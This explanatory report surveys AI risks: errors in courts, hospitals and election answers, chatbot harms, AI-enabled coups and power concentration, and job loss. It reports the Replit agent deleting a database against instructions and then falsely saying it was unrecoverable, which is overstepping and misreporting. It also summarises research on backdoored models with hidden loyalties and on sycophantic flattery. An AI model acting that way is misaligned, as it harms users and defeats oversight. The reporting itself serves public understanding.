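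An invented court case is the easiest mistake to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes newer errors that look like ordinary legal writing. A model may cite a real case for a point the case does not support, rely on a ruling that a higher court has set aside, or concede something the client did not need to give up. Free software can show whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice a needless concession.

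Tools made for lawyers have the same weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they looked up real documents before answering. The study appeared in 2025 and tested older models, so today's rates may be lower.

Scientific papers also contain references invented by AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and found at least 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. Journals and the sites that host early drafts caught only a fraction of them. No opposing lawyer looks for false references in a research paper, and other researchers may copy them.

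### Automated decisions about benefits and health

A faulty decision can do more harm than a false answer, because the person affected often cannot ignore it. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It followed rules written by people and was not a trained model, but it shows what happens when an agency lets a computer decide. MiDAS often treated mismatched records as fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

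The state later reviewed the results and found that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong in the 40,195 cases MiDAS had decided by itself, compared with 44% in the 22,589 cases where staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. Still, a 44% error rate suggests that staff involvement was a weak safeguard against false accusations.

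Hospitals have also relied on models that worked badly. A widely used program from the company Epic warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in 38,455 hospital stays, the program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Epic disputed the analysis and later revised the program. Doctors could still spot sepsis without an alarm, so not every missed warning led to missed treatment. The many false alarms were also dangerous, because staff who hear too many stop responding.

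### Wrong answers about voting

Voting rules are hard for chatbots to get right because the rules differ from place to place and change before each election. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a November report by the US broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, an error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

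Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the developer interface with the website and got similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to a separate test in which NPR's reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, saying this was not how most voters use ChatGPT.

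Other teams have got very different results. In early 2024, experts convened by the AI Democracy Projects (2024) asked five models 26 questions. None of the models correctly said that Texas bars voters from wearing a campaign hat at the polls, and PBS reports that the experts rated more than half of all answers inaccurate. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search twice and found no factual errors the second time. But Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which more than a third of answers about elections contained a factual error.

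| Source | Time of test | What the researchers tested | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBS | January 2024 | Five models | More than half |
| States United | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google AI, six states | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI, three states | 0% |
| Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots, questions about elections | Nearly 36% |
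| Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Seven chatbots and search tools, voting logistics | 13.9% |

The researchers asked different questions and defined errors differently, so the table doesn't show a trend. Even the two rounds by States United covered different states. A correct answer can also be incomplete. In the round without errors, ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers. Checking that website is the best protection against errors, since the office that sets a deadline publishes it there.

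### Chatbots and vulnerable users

A mistaken answer can do much more harm to someone who is ill, very young or in despair. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that it then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general also accused it of "coaching people to commit suicide". The states want changes to the product as well as penalties and damages, according to Kanchwala's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* (2026).

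OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. Florida had already sued in June, British Columbia followed in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

A court has to test these allegations before anyone can treat them as findings. A conversation log can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger.

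The evidence is better for the first part of the alleged chain than for the last. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said training on users' thumbs-up ratings might have contributed. That fits with Claude's users giving high ratings to conversations that distorted their judgement. A model that learns to please its users may agree with someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them, when a friend would suggest seeing a doctor.

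OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a rare failure can therefore reach many people who are too distressed to judge the answer, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress.

Some chatbots may help such people. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues with 210 adults, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among those who used the team's chatbot, much more than among those on a waiting list. The team had designed the chatbot for therapy and monitored its conversations for signs of danger, so the result is weak evidence about how a general chatbot would affect a lonely teenager.

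In a case involving a much smaller harm, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Willison (2026) quotes a similar argument that a company should be liable for its AI's errors if it would be liable for a human writer's, because otherwise it could escape blame by replacing its staff with AI.

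### What incident databases count

Lists of AI failures show what can go wrong, but their totals are not error rates. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark, so it omits fake citations that nobody checked. But it also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was to blame, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases in its total of 100.

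Nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and others have prepared with AI, so we can't calculate a rate. If there were 1,000 known cases among a million such documents in one year, and 2,000 among four million in the next, the total would have doubled while the rate halved. The total would also change if judges looked for fakes more or less closely, even if lawyers made the same number of mistakes.

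The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI failure, collects press reports and groups those about the same event. One entry groups 45 reports about a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had banned an account that turned out to belong to the suspect, but had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The entry uses the word "allegedly", and it concerns a decision by the company's staff more than a mistake by the model. Journalists write far more about a shooting than about a thousand wrongly refused loans, so a database that relies on the press will overrepresent dramatic events.

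### How many mistakes are too many?

Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in a thousand is wrong. That makes a million wrong answers a day. Most would do no harm, because it rarely matters if someone gets the wrong release date for a film. If 1% of the errors concerned something important, such as the dose of a medicine, that would be 10,000 a day. If one in ten of the users who received those errors acted on them without checking, 1,000 people a day would be affected.

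These figures are invented, and on some subjects the real error rate is far higher. In October's test of voting answers, it was 139 times the invented rate. The share of errors that people act on matters just as much, but hardly anyone has measured it.

A million errors is also a small number if people would have made more. If human advisers got one answer in a hundred wrong, they would make ten million mistakes on the same billion questions. Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults who see a doctor outside hospital experience a diagnostic error each year.

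The fairest comparison is between people with AI and people without it. Kristina Lång and colleagues compared the two in a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 80,000 women. The clinics used AI to help decide how many radiologists should read each scan. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The rate of false alarms was the same, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. So if AI works well and the clinic organises the work around it, it can reduce errors in the same field where misleading suggestions fooled experienced doctors.

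An AI system can make mistakes as often as the people it replaces without doing the same amount of harm. A thousand caseworkers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one of them treats unfairly may do better with another. If one system replaces them all, it will make the same mistake about everyone in the same position. Those applicants have nobody else to turn to until somebody notices the mistake, but they are then easier to help because one correction fixes every case.

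The fear of harm from AI mistakes is serious as of December 2026, because courts, hospitals and public agencies have already recorded every step from mistake to harm. Whether AI makes more mistakes than people depends on the task, and for many tasks nobody has compared them.

### Which failures the public notices

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested how well people can foresee failures. They gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, most of them modelled on real incidents. In one, the participant asks for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Some people read only this and said what might go wrong. Others also read that the recipe contained nuts, and judged how likely such a mistake was.

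Participants mostly thought of failures they could see on the screen. When asked what might go wrong, 26.7% of the answers mentioned made-up information and 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or problems in how developers collect and use data. More than half of their comments on what AI can do were entirely positive, and one person described it as "non biased and fact based".

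The researchers collected the answers in August 2025 from people who knew AI unusually well, 93% of whom had used a tool of this kind. Most scenarios asked them to imagine being the user, which may explain why few thought of malicious users. The pattern still makes sense, because a user can notice an invented country or a strange recipe, but a patient sees nothing wrong when a biased program passes them over for extra care. Finding that kind of error requires comparing the results for thousands of patients, as Obermeyer's team did.

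When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the risks, 48.9% of respondents named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, and only 11.6% named users. Users can check a citation, but they have no access to the data that would reveal a bias.

### Better models and costlier mistakes

Models now make fewer of the simple errors that made them notorious. The clearest signs are the lack of factual errors in States United's second round and the apparent fall in invented court cases. But a lower error rate can make people less careful. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a wary user catches 90% of those errors, so 1% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, but the user trusts it and catches only 20% of the errors, 1.6% go unnoticed. The students in the flight simulator behaved in much this way.

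Agents also act on their own output, so a person has no chance to catch the mistake first. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although its user had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Real agents do correct many of their own mistakes, and most mistakes are easy to undo. The more harmful ones involve payments, deletions and messages to other people. A company can limit the damage by keeping backups that the agent cannot access and requiring a person to approve any irreversible step.

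## Could AI put too much power in a few hands?

Rulers and employers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, and members of parliament got inside and voted within hours to lift the decree. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had followed their orders passively.

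*Concentration of power* means that a few people, companies or governments gain control that others can no longer check. Soldiers can check power by refusing orders, officials by leaking documents, and workers by going on strike. If AI does their work, whoever controls the AI needs fewer people to cooperate. People could lose influence this way without anyone planning it, but someone could also use AI deliberately to gain power.

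Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 senior people, each with a 90% chance of going along. The chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI can replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81%. In reality, officers don't decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning. Still, an AI system that never refuses would clearly be useful to a plotter.

### How AI could make a coup easier

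Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state. They think a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could do this, including in an established democracy. Davidson, who works at the Forethought research institute, also discusses the argument on the AXRP podcast in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

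One danger is that developers build AI systems to obey a particular leader. Soldiers in many countries swear an oath to the constitution and must refuse a clearly illegal order. A military AI that follows its commander's instructions has no such limit unless its developers add one.

Someone with access to the training process might also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests but to serve that person when it mattered. If the model then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Armies and ministries might install these systems without knowing whom they served.

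Exclusive access to a powerful model is a separate danger, even if nobody has tampered with the model. If one group had a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, it could run thousands of copies while its opponents relied on people and weaker AI.

Researchers have tested parts of the argument about secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023, and code with hidden flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden aim. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, not examine its training data or inner workings. In both experiments the researchers had planted the flaws themselves,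 and neither involved a model loyal to a person. The experiments show that a hidden loyalty is technically plausible, and that inspectors need unusually good access to find one.

A coup also needs force, or a believable threat of it. No army could yet hold a capital city with drones and robots alone. Plotters would find AI more useful for office work, such as drafting decrees or working out which officers to replace. They would also be taking a risk, because a system powerful enough to overthrow a government might be misaligned, and they would have just removed the people who could have stopped it.

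AI could also make coups harder. If a model reliably refuses illegal orders, every copy of it will refuse them, including orders that a frightened conscript might obey. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to build this refusal into models, have outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

### Who owns the models, chips and data centres?

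Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

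Some of the best-known AI companies depend on these owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, and Anthropic used about 1.2 million. Both companies rent nearly all of it. Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and also competes with it through its own model, Gemini.

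Five leading AI developers, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, although their share was rising. Other companies could use the rest to compete, if they can pay for it.

Market shares depend on what people count:

| What is counted | Date | Largest shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
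| Ownership of AI computing power | End of 2025 | Five American companies, 71% together | Epoch AI |
| Spending on cloud services of all kinds | Third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Haranas |
| Chatbot market, apparently by monthly users | End of May 2026 | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | InternetUA |
| Sessions on six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT more than 81% | EconoTimes |

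The cloud figures come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The chatbot shares come from InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026), which reports data from the research firm Sensor Tower. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives the much higher figure for ChatGPT. Both chatbot estimates can be right. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month is a monthly user of both, but nearly all their sessions are on ChatGPT.

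Competition regulators often measure a market's concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under 2023 US guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The cloud market scores about 1,350, but the chatbot market scores at least 3,000 by monthly users and more than 6,500 by sessions.

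A large market share gives a company less power if its customers can easily leave. InternetUA reports that ChatGPT had more than half of the market in January 2026, and that its share fell partly because some users lost trust after OpenAI signed a deal with the US military. Leaving the companies that own the data centres is much harder, since a new data centre costs billions of dollars and usually takes years to build. If wages make up a shrinking share of income, more of the gains from AI will also go to these owners.

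### Surveillance and censorship

Before the Berlin Wall fell, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or roughly one for every 180 people, as well as a huge network of informants. Stasi employees had to open letters by hand and listen to recorded calls. An AI model can transcribe calls, translate them and pick out the ones that criticise the government, so a state can watch far more people with far fewer staff. That also leaves fewer employees who might warn the victims.

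China offers the best evidence that AI surveillance works as a means of political control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of local unrest with local government purchases and found that officials bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases made later unrest less likely. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by police in Xinjiang and found that the data system behind it flagged people for such things as using an unusual amount of electricity.

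Other governments use similar tools. Reuters examined more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that facial recognition had helped police detain hundreds of protesters, some as they entered the Moscow metro. American immigration officers can identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. Police can use the same technology to find a murderer or a missing child, so the danger depends largely on what the law allows and whether courts enforce it. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as searching for kidnap victims.

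Governments also control what AI tells people. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In January 2025 the testing company Promptfoo put 1,360 politically sensitive questions to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which refused to answer about 85% of them. But a government can censor a chatbot within its borders more easily than it can censor every copy of a model. DeepSeek had published the model's files, and within weeks the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that answered such questions.

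### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows how hard it is to decide who should limit the use of AI. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

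Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that under her ruling the military may choose another supplier but may not tell its contractors to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

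A month later, an appeals court in Washington decided the other case 2–1 for the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found ample support for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges held that the government had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's political views. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

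Either the government or an AI company could end up with too much power. If the government can use AI without limits, it can give an AI system tasks that officials and soldiers might refuse. If a company sets the limits, its executives, whom voters cannot remove, can overrule an elected government. Government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot inspect them as it would inspect hardware. This worry is reasonable, and Davidson and his co-authors have the same one about secret loyalties. However, Lin found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

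OpenAI's deal also shows that one company's refusal is a weak check when a rival wants the contract. Companies may refuse less often if they lose money by doing so. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for turning down the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would be a stronger safeguard than contract terms, and the politicians who wrote it would be accountable to voters.

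### Lobbying and slanted chatbots

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation.

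The industry doesn't always get its way. Many technology companies and investors supported a proposed ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop it in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order, which didn't need a vote in Congress, directing the federal government to challenge such laws in court. It is hard to tell how much lobbying influenced the order, because Trump also had other reasons, such as competition with China.

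The owner of a popular chatbot can also change what millions of people read by editing a few lines of instructions. In May 2025 Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Two months later, users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects.

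Users spotted these cases quickly because the answers were so odd. A chatbot that described one party's policies a little more warmly than another's would be much harder to catch. Experiments have shown that chatbots can shift voters' opinions, but there is no evidence that an owner has changed an election result this way.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some think companies should stop training new ones altogether. The sources are anonymous, but both companies have shown what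 unreleased models can do by publishing mathematical results, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Keeping a dangerous model from the public makes some kinds of misuse harder, since a criminal cannot rent it. But this does not protect the public from the company or the model itself. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

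A company that keeps its best model secret can use it to build the next one, which widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. If two companies start level and one has a private model that doubles the speed of its research, that company will be a year ahead after one year. If its next model doubles the speed again, it will gain another three years in the following twelve months. The gap would probably grow more slowly than this, because research also needs chips and experiments.

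Outsiders also lose the chance to prepare. When a company releases a model, researchers test it, security teams use it to repair their software, and journalists and politicians learn what it can do. If nobody outside has seen the model, a government has to rely on the company's description of it, and few Americans trust AI companies. A few employees may be the only people able to object, as the soldiers in Seoul were.

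A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires the largest AI developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Summaries are less informative than inspections, though, and most countries require neither.

### What holds concentration back?

Competition is the best reason to doubt that one company will dominate AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have leading models, and customers can compare them within minutes. This competition limits each company's power, but it would do little to limit a government with power over all three.

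Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers, whatever its maker later decides. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. But that estimate covers only closed models the public could use. If a company's private model is six months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model three months behind the public one is about nine months behind the private one. Developers can also train open-weight models on the answers of stronger public models, but not on those of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

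How much someone can do with a downloaded open-weight model depends on how many chips they have. A person with ten chips can run a few copies, while a company with a million can run vast numbers of them. Open-weight models therefore protect better against censorship or high prices than against a group that controls most of the computing power.

Courts can restrain both companies and governments, but slowly. The US government sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance of internet search. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, but didn't decide on the remedies until September 2025. He ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition. A five-year lawsuit works tolerably well when a market changes over decades, but it would be little use against a company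 that gained a decisive lead in a year.

### Wide access or central control?

Some people think central control would be safer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Among millions of people, somebody would use it, so only extremely effective policing could prevent disaster. If AI made starting an epidemic that easy, letting everyone have the strongest models would be reckless. Bostrom acknowledged that such policing could itself lead to tyranny.

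Remedies for misuse often make concentration worse. A safety test that costs $10 million is a small expense for Google but could bankrupt a new competitor. Software that scans conversations for planned shootings can also find people planning a protest. Remedies for concentration can also make misuse worse. Publishing a model's files takes power away from its maker, but anyone can then remove the safeguards, and the maker cannot recall the files.

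To illustrate the conflict, suppose each organisation with a very powerful model has a 1% chance a year of letting it reach someone who uses it to cause a catastrophe. Each also has a 10% chance of trying to seize power with its model, and each of the other organisations has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt.

| Organisations with the model | Catastrophic misuse | Successful seizure of power |
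|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 20 | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 0% |

Among these made-up cases, five organisations give the lowest total risk, but no number removes both dangers. The example also understates the risk of having five, because five companies in one country might all have to obey the same government, and would then count as one.

Companies can reduce the conflict by letting others use a model without giving them its files. Courts, opposition parties, universities and other countries' governments could use the strongest model on the company's computers, while the company watched for misuse and corrected faults. That would narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders with less risk than publishing the model. But the company could still read users' questions or cut off anyone it disliked, so users would need legal rights to access and privacy.

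The fear of concentrated power is serious as of December 2026. Governments are using AI to watch and censor people, and a handful of companies own most AI chips. A company or government could plausibly gain a large lead with models that outsiders cannot examine, since the models exist and the companies' staff are debating whether to keep them private. A coup mainly by AI is still conjecture, because it would require systems that can replace most of the people a ruler depends on. Armies and police forces could bring one closer long before such systems exist if they bought AI that obeys whoever is in charge, legally or not.

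## Will AI take most people's jobs?

Job loss is the most common fear about AI in American polls, and it is spreading. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults what AI would do to the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Of these, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an even faster rise on a question about the next ten years, with the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs going from 62% to 75% in one year.

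Neither poll included a question about how many jobs would be lost. People who say "fewer jobs" may mean that graduates already struggle to find openings, that AI will put millions out of work within years, or that paid work will end. These claims need separate evidence, because a bad year for young programmers, for example, is a poor guide to whether anyone will have a job in 2060.

### What happens when a machine does part of a job

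Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An accountant enters figures, checks them, explains tax rules and reassures clients. If a machine takes over one of these tasks, demand for accountants can fall or rise.

Suppose each client takes an accountant four hours a month, two for entering figures and two for advice. A firm with 400 clients then needs 1,600 hours a month, or ten accountants working 160 hours each. Software that enters the figures halves the time per client. The firm can then cut its prices, and the number of accountants it needs depends on how many new clients the lower prices attract.

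| What happens (invented figures) | Hours per client | Clients | Accountants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 4 | 400 | 10 |
| Software enters the figures, no new clients | 2 | 400 | 5 |
| Lower prices attract half as many clients again | 2 | 600 | 7.5 |
| Lower prices triple the number of clients | 2 | 1,200 | 15 |
| 600 clients, who also buy a new one-hour service | 3 | 600 | 11.25 |
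| Software does everything, including the new service | 0 | Any number | 0 |

A firm with ten accountants needs twice as many clients to keep them all if software does half the work, and ten times as many if it does nine-tenths. Growth in demand therefore protects jobs less and less as machines do more of the work.

Cash machines are the classic case of demand making up for automation. The economist James Bessen found that the average American city bank branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of branches by more than 40%. The total number of tellers did not fall until later, when customers began to bank by phone.

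The effect on workers also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. If it takes over the easy ones, the job requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they may earn more. If it takes over the hard ones, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers who had memorised a city's streets, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall.

New tasks are the main reason two centuries of machinery did not leave most people idle. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. People got this work because machines could not do it. The pattern breaks only if machines can do the new tasks too, as happened with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, because engines had taken over the pulling and horses could not learn other work worth the cost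 of their feed. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that the same might happen to workers.

### Young people are finding fewer openings

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, roughly the share of tasks that a language model could do in half the time or less. Software development and customer service are highly exposed. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, compared with 6% overall.

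But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. In July 2025, that shortfall was 15%. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, rather than help them with their own work.

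The researchers call these facts early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations remains about 18 percentage points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. This might mean that demand for graduates has fallen for some other reason, or that AI mainly affects the work graduates do. The shortfall is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

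Graduates' records show a similar pattern. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) ranked college subjects by how exposed their graduates' usual jobs are to AI. Computer science, accounting and journalism came near the top, and nursing and education near the bottom. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that graduates in the most exposed subjects became five percentage points less likely to find work at first, and that their initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of that fall came from lower pay in the industries that usually hire them, and the rest from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. The effect shrinks as graduates gain experience.

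But young workers have seen similar relative declines in employment without AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made the same kind of comparison for earlier slumps. Relative to older workers and to other industries, young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% in the recent period, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in those industries also lost jobs in the earlier slumps, which did not clearly happen this time. There was no recession between 2023 and 2025, so the recent decline needs another explanation, and AI is a plausible one.

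Meng and Chen also point to conflicting studies of individual employers. One found that American firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors, and another found that firms using an AI coding assistant hired more entry-level engineers. Researchers in Denmark found no decline among young workers that they could tie to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* doubts that exposure to AI explains young graduates' difficulties, and notes that more young graduates worked in jobs that need no degree in 2017 than do today.

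As of December 2026, the fear of fewer job openings for some groups is serious. The decline among young people in jobs exposed to AI has lasted for years and has appeared in several kinds of data. It is still uncertain how much of the decline AI has caused.

### The missing office jobs

Office workers of all ages may also have fewer openings. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the totals as about 31.9 million jobs against an expected 33.4 million, a gap of between 4% and 5%. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy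 has added 4.4 million jobs.

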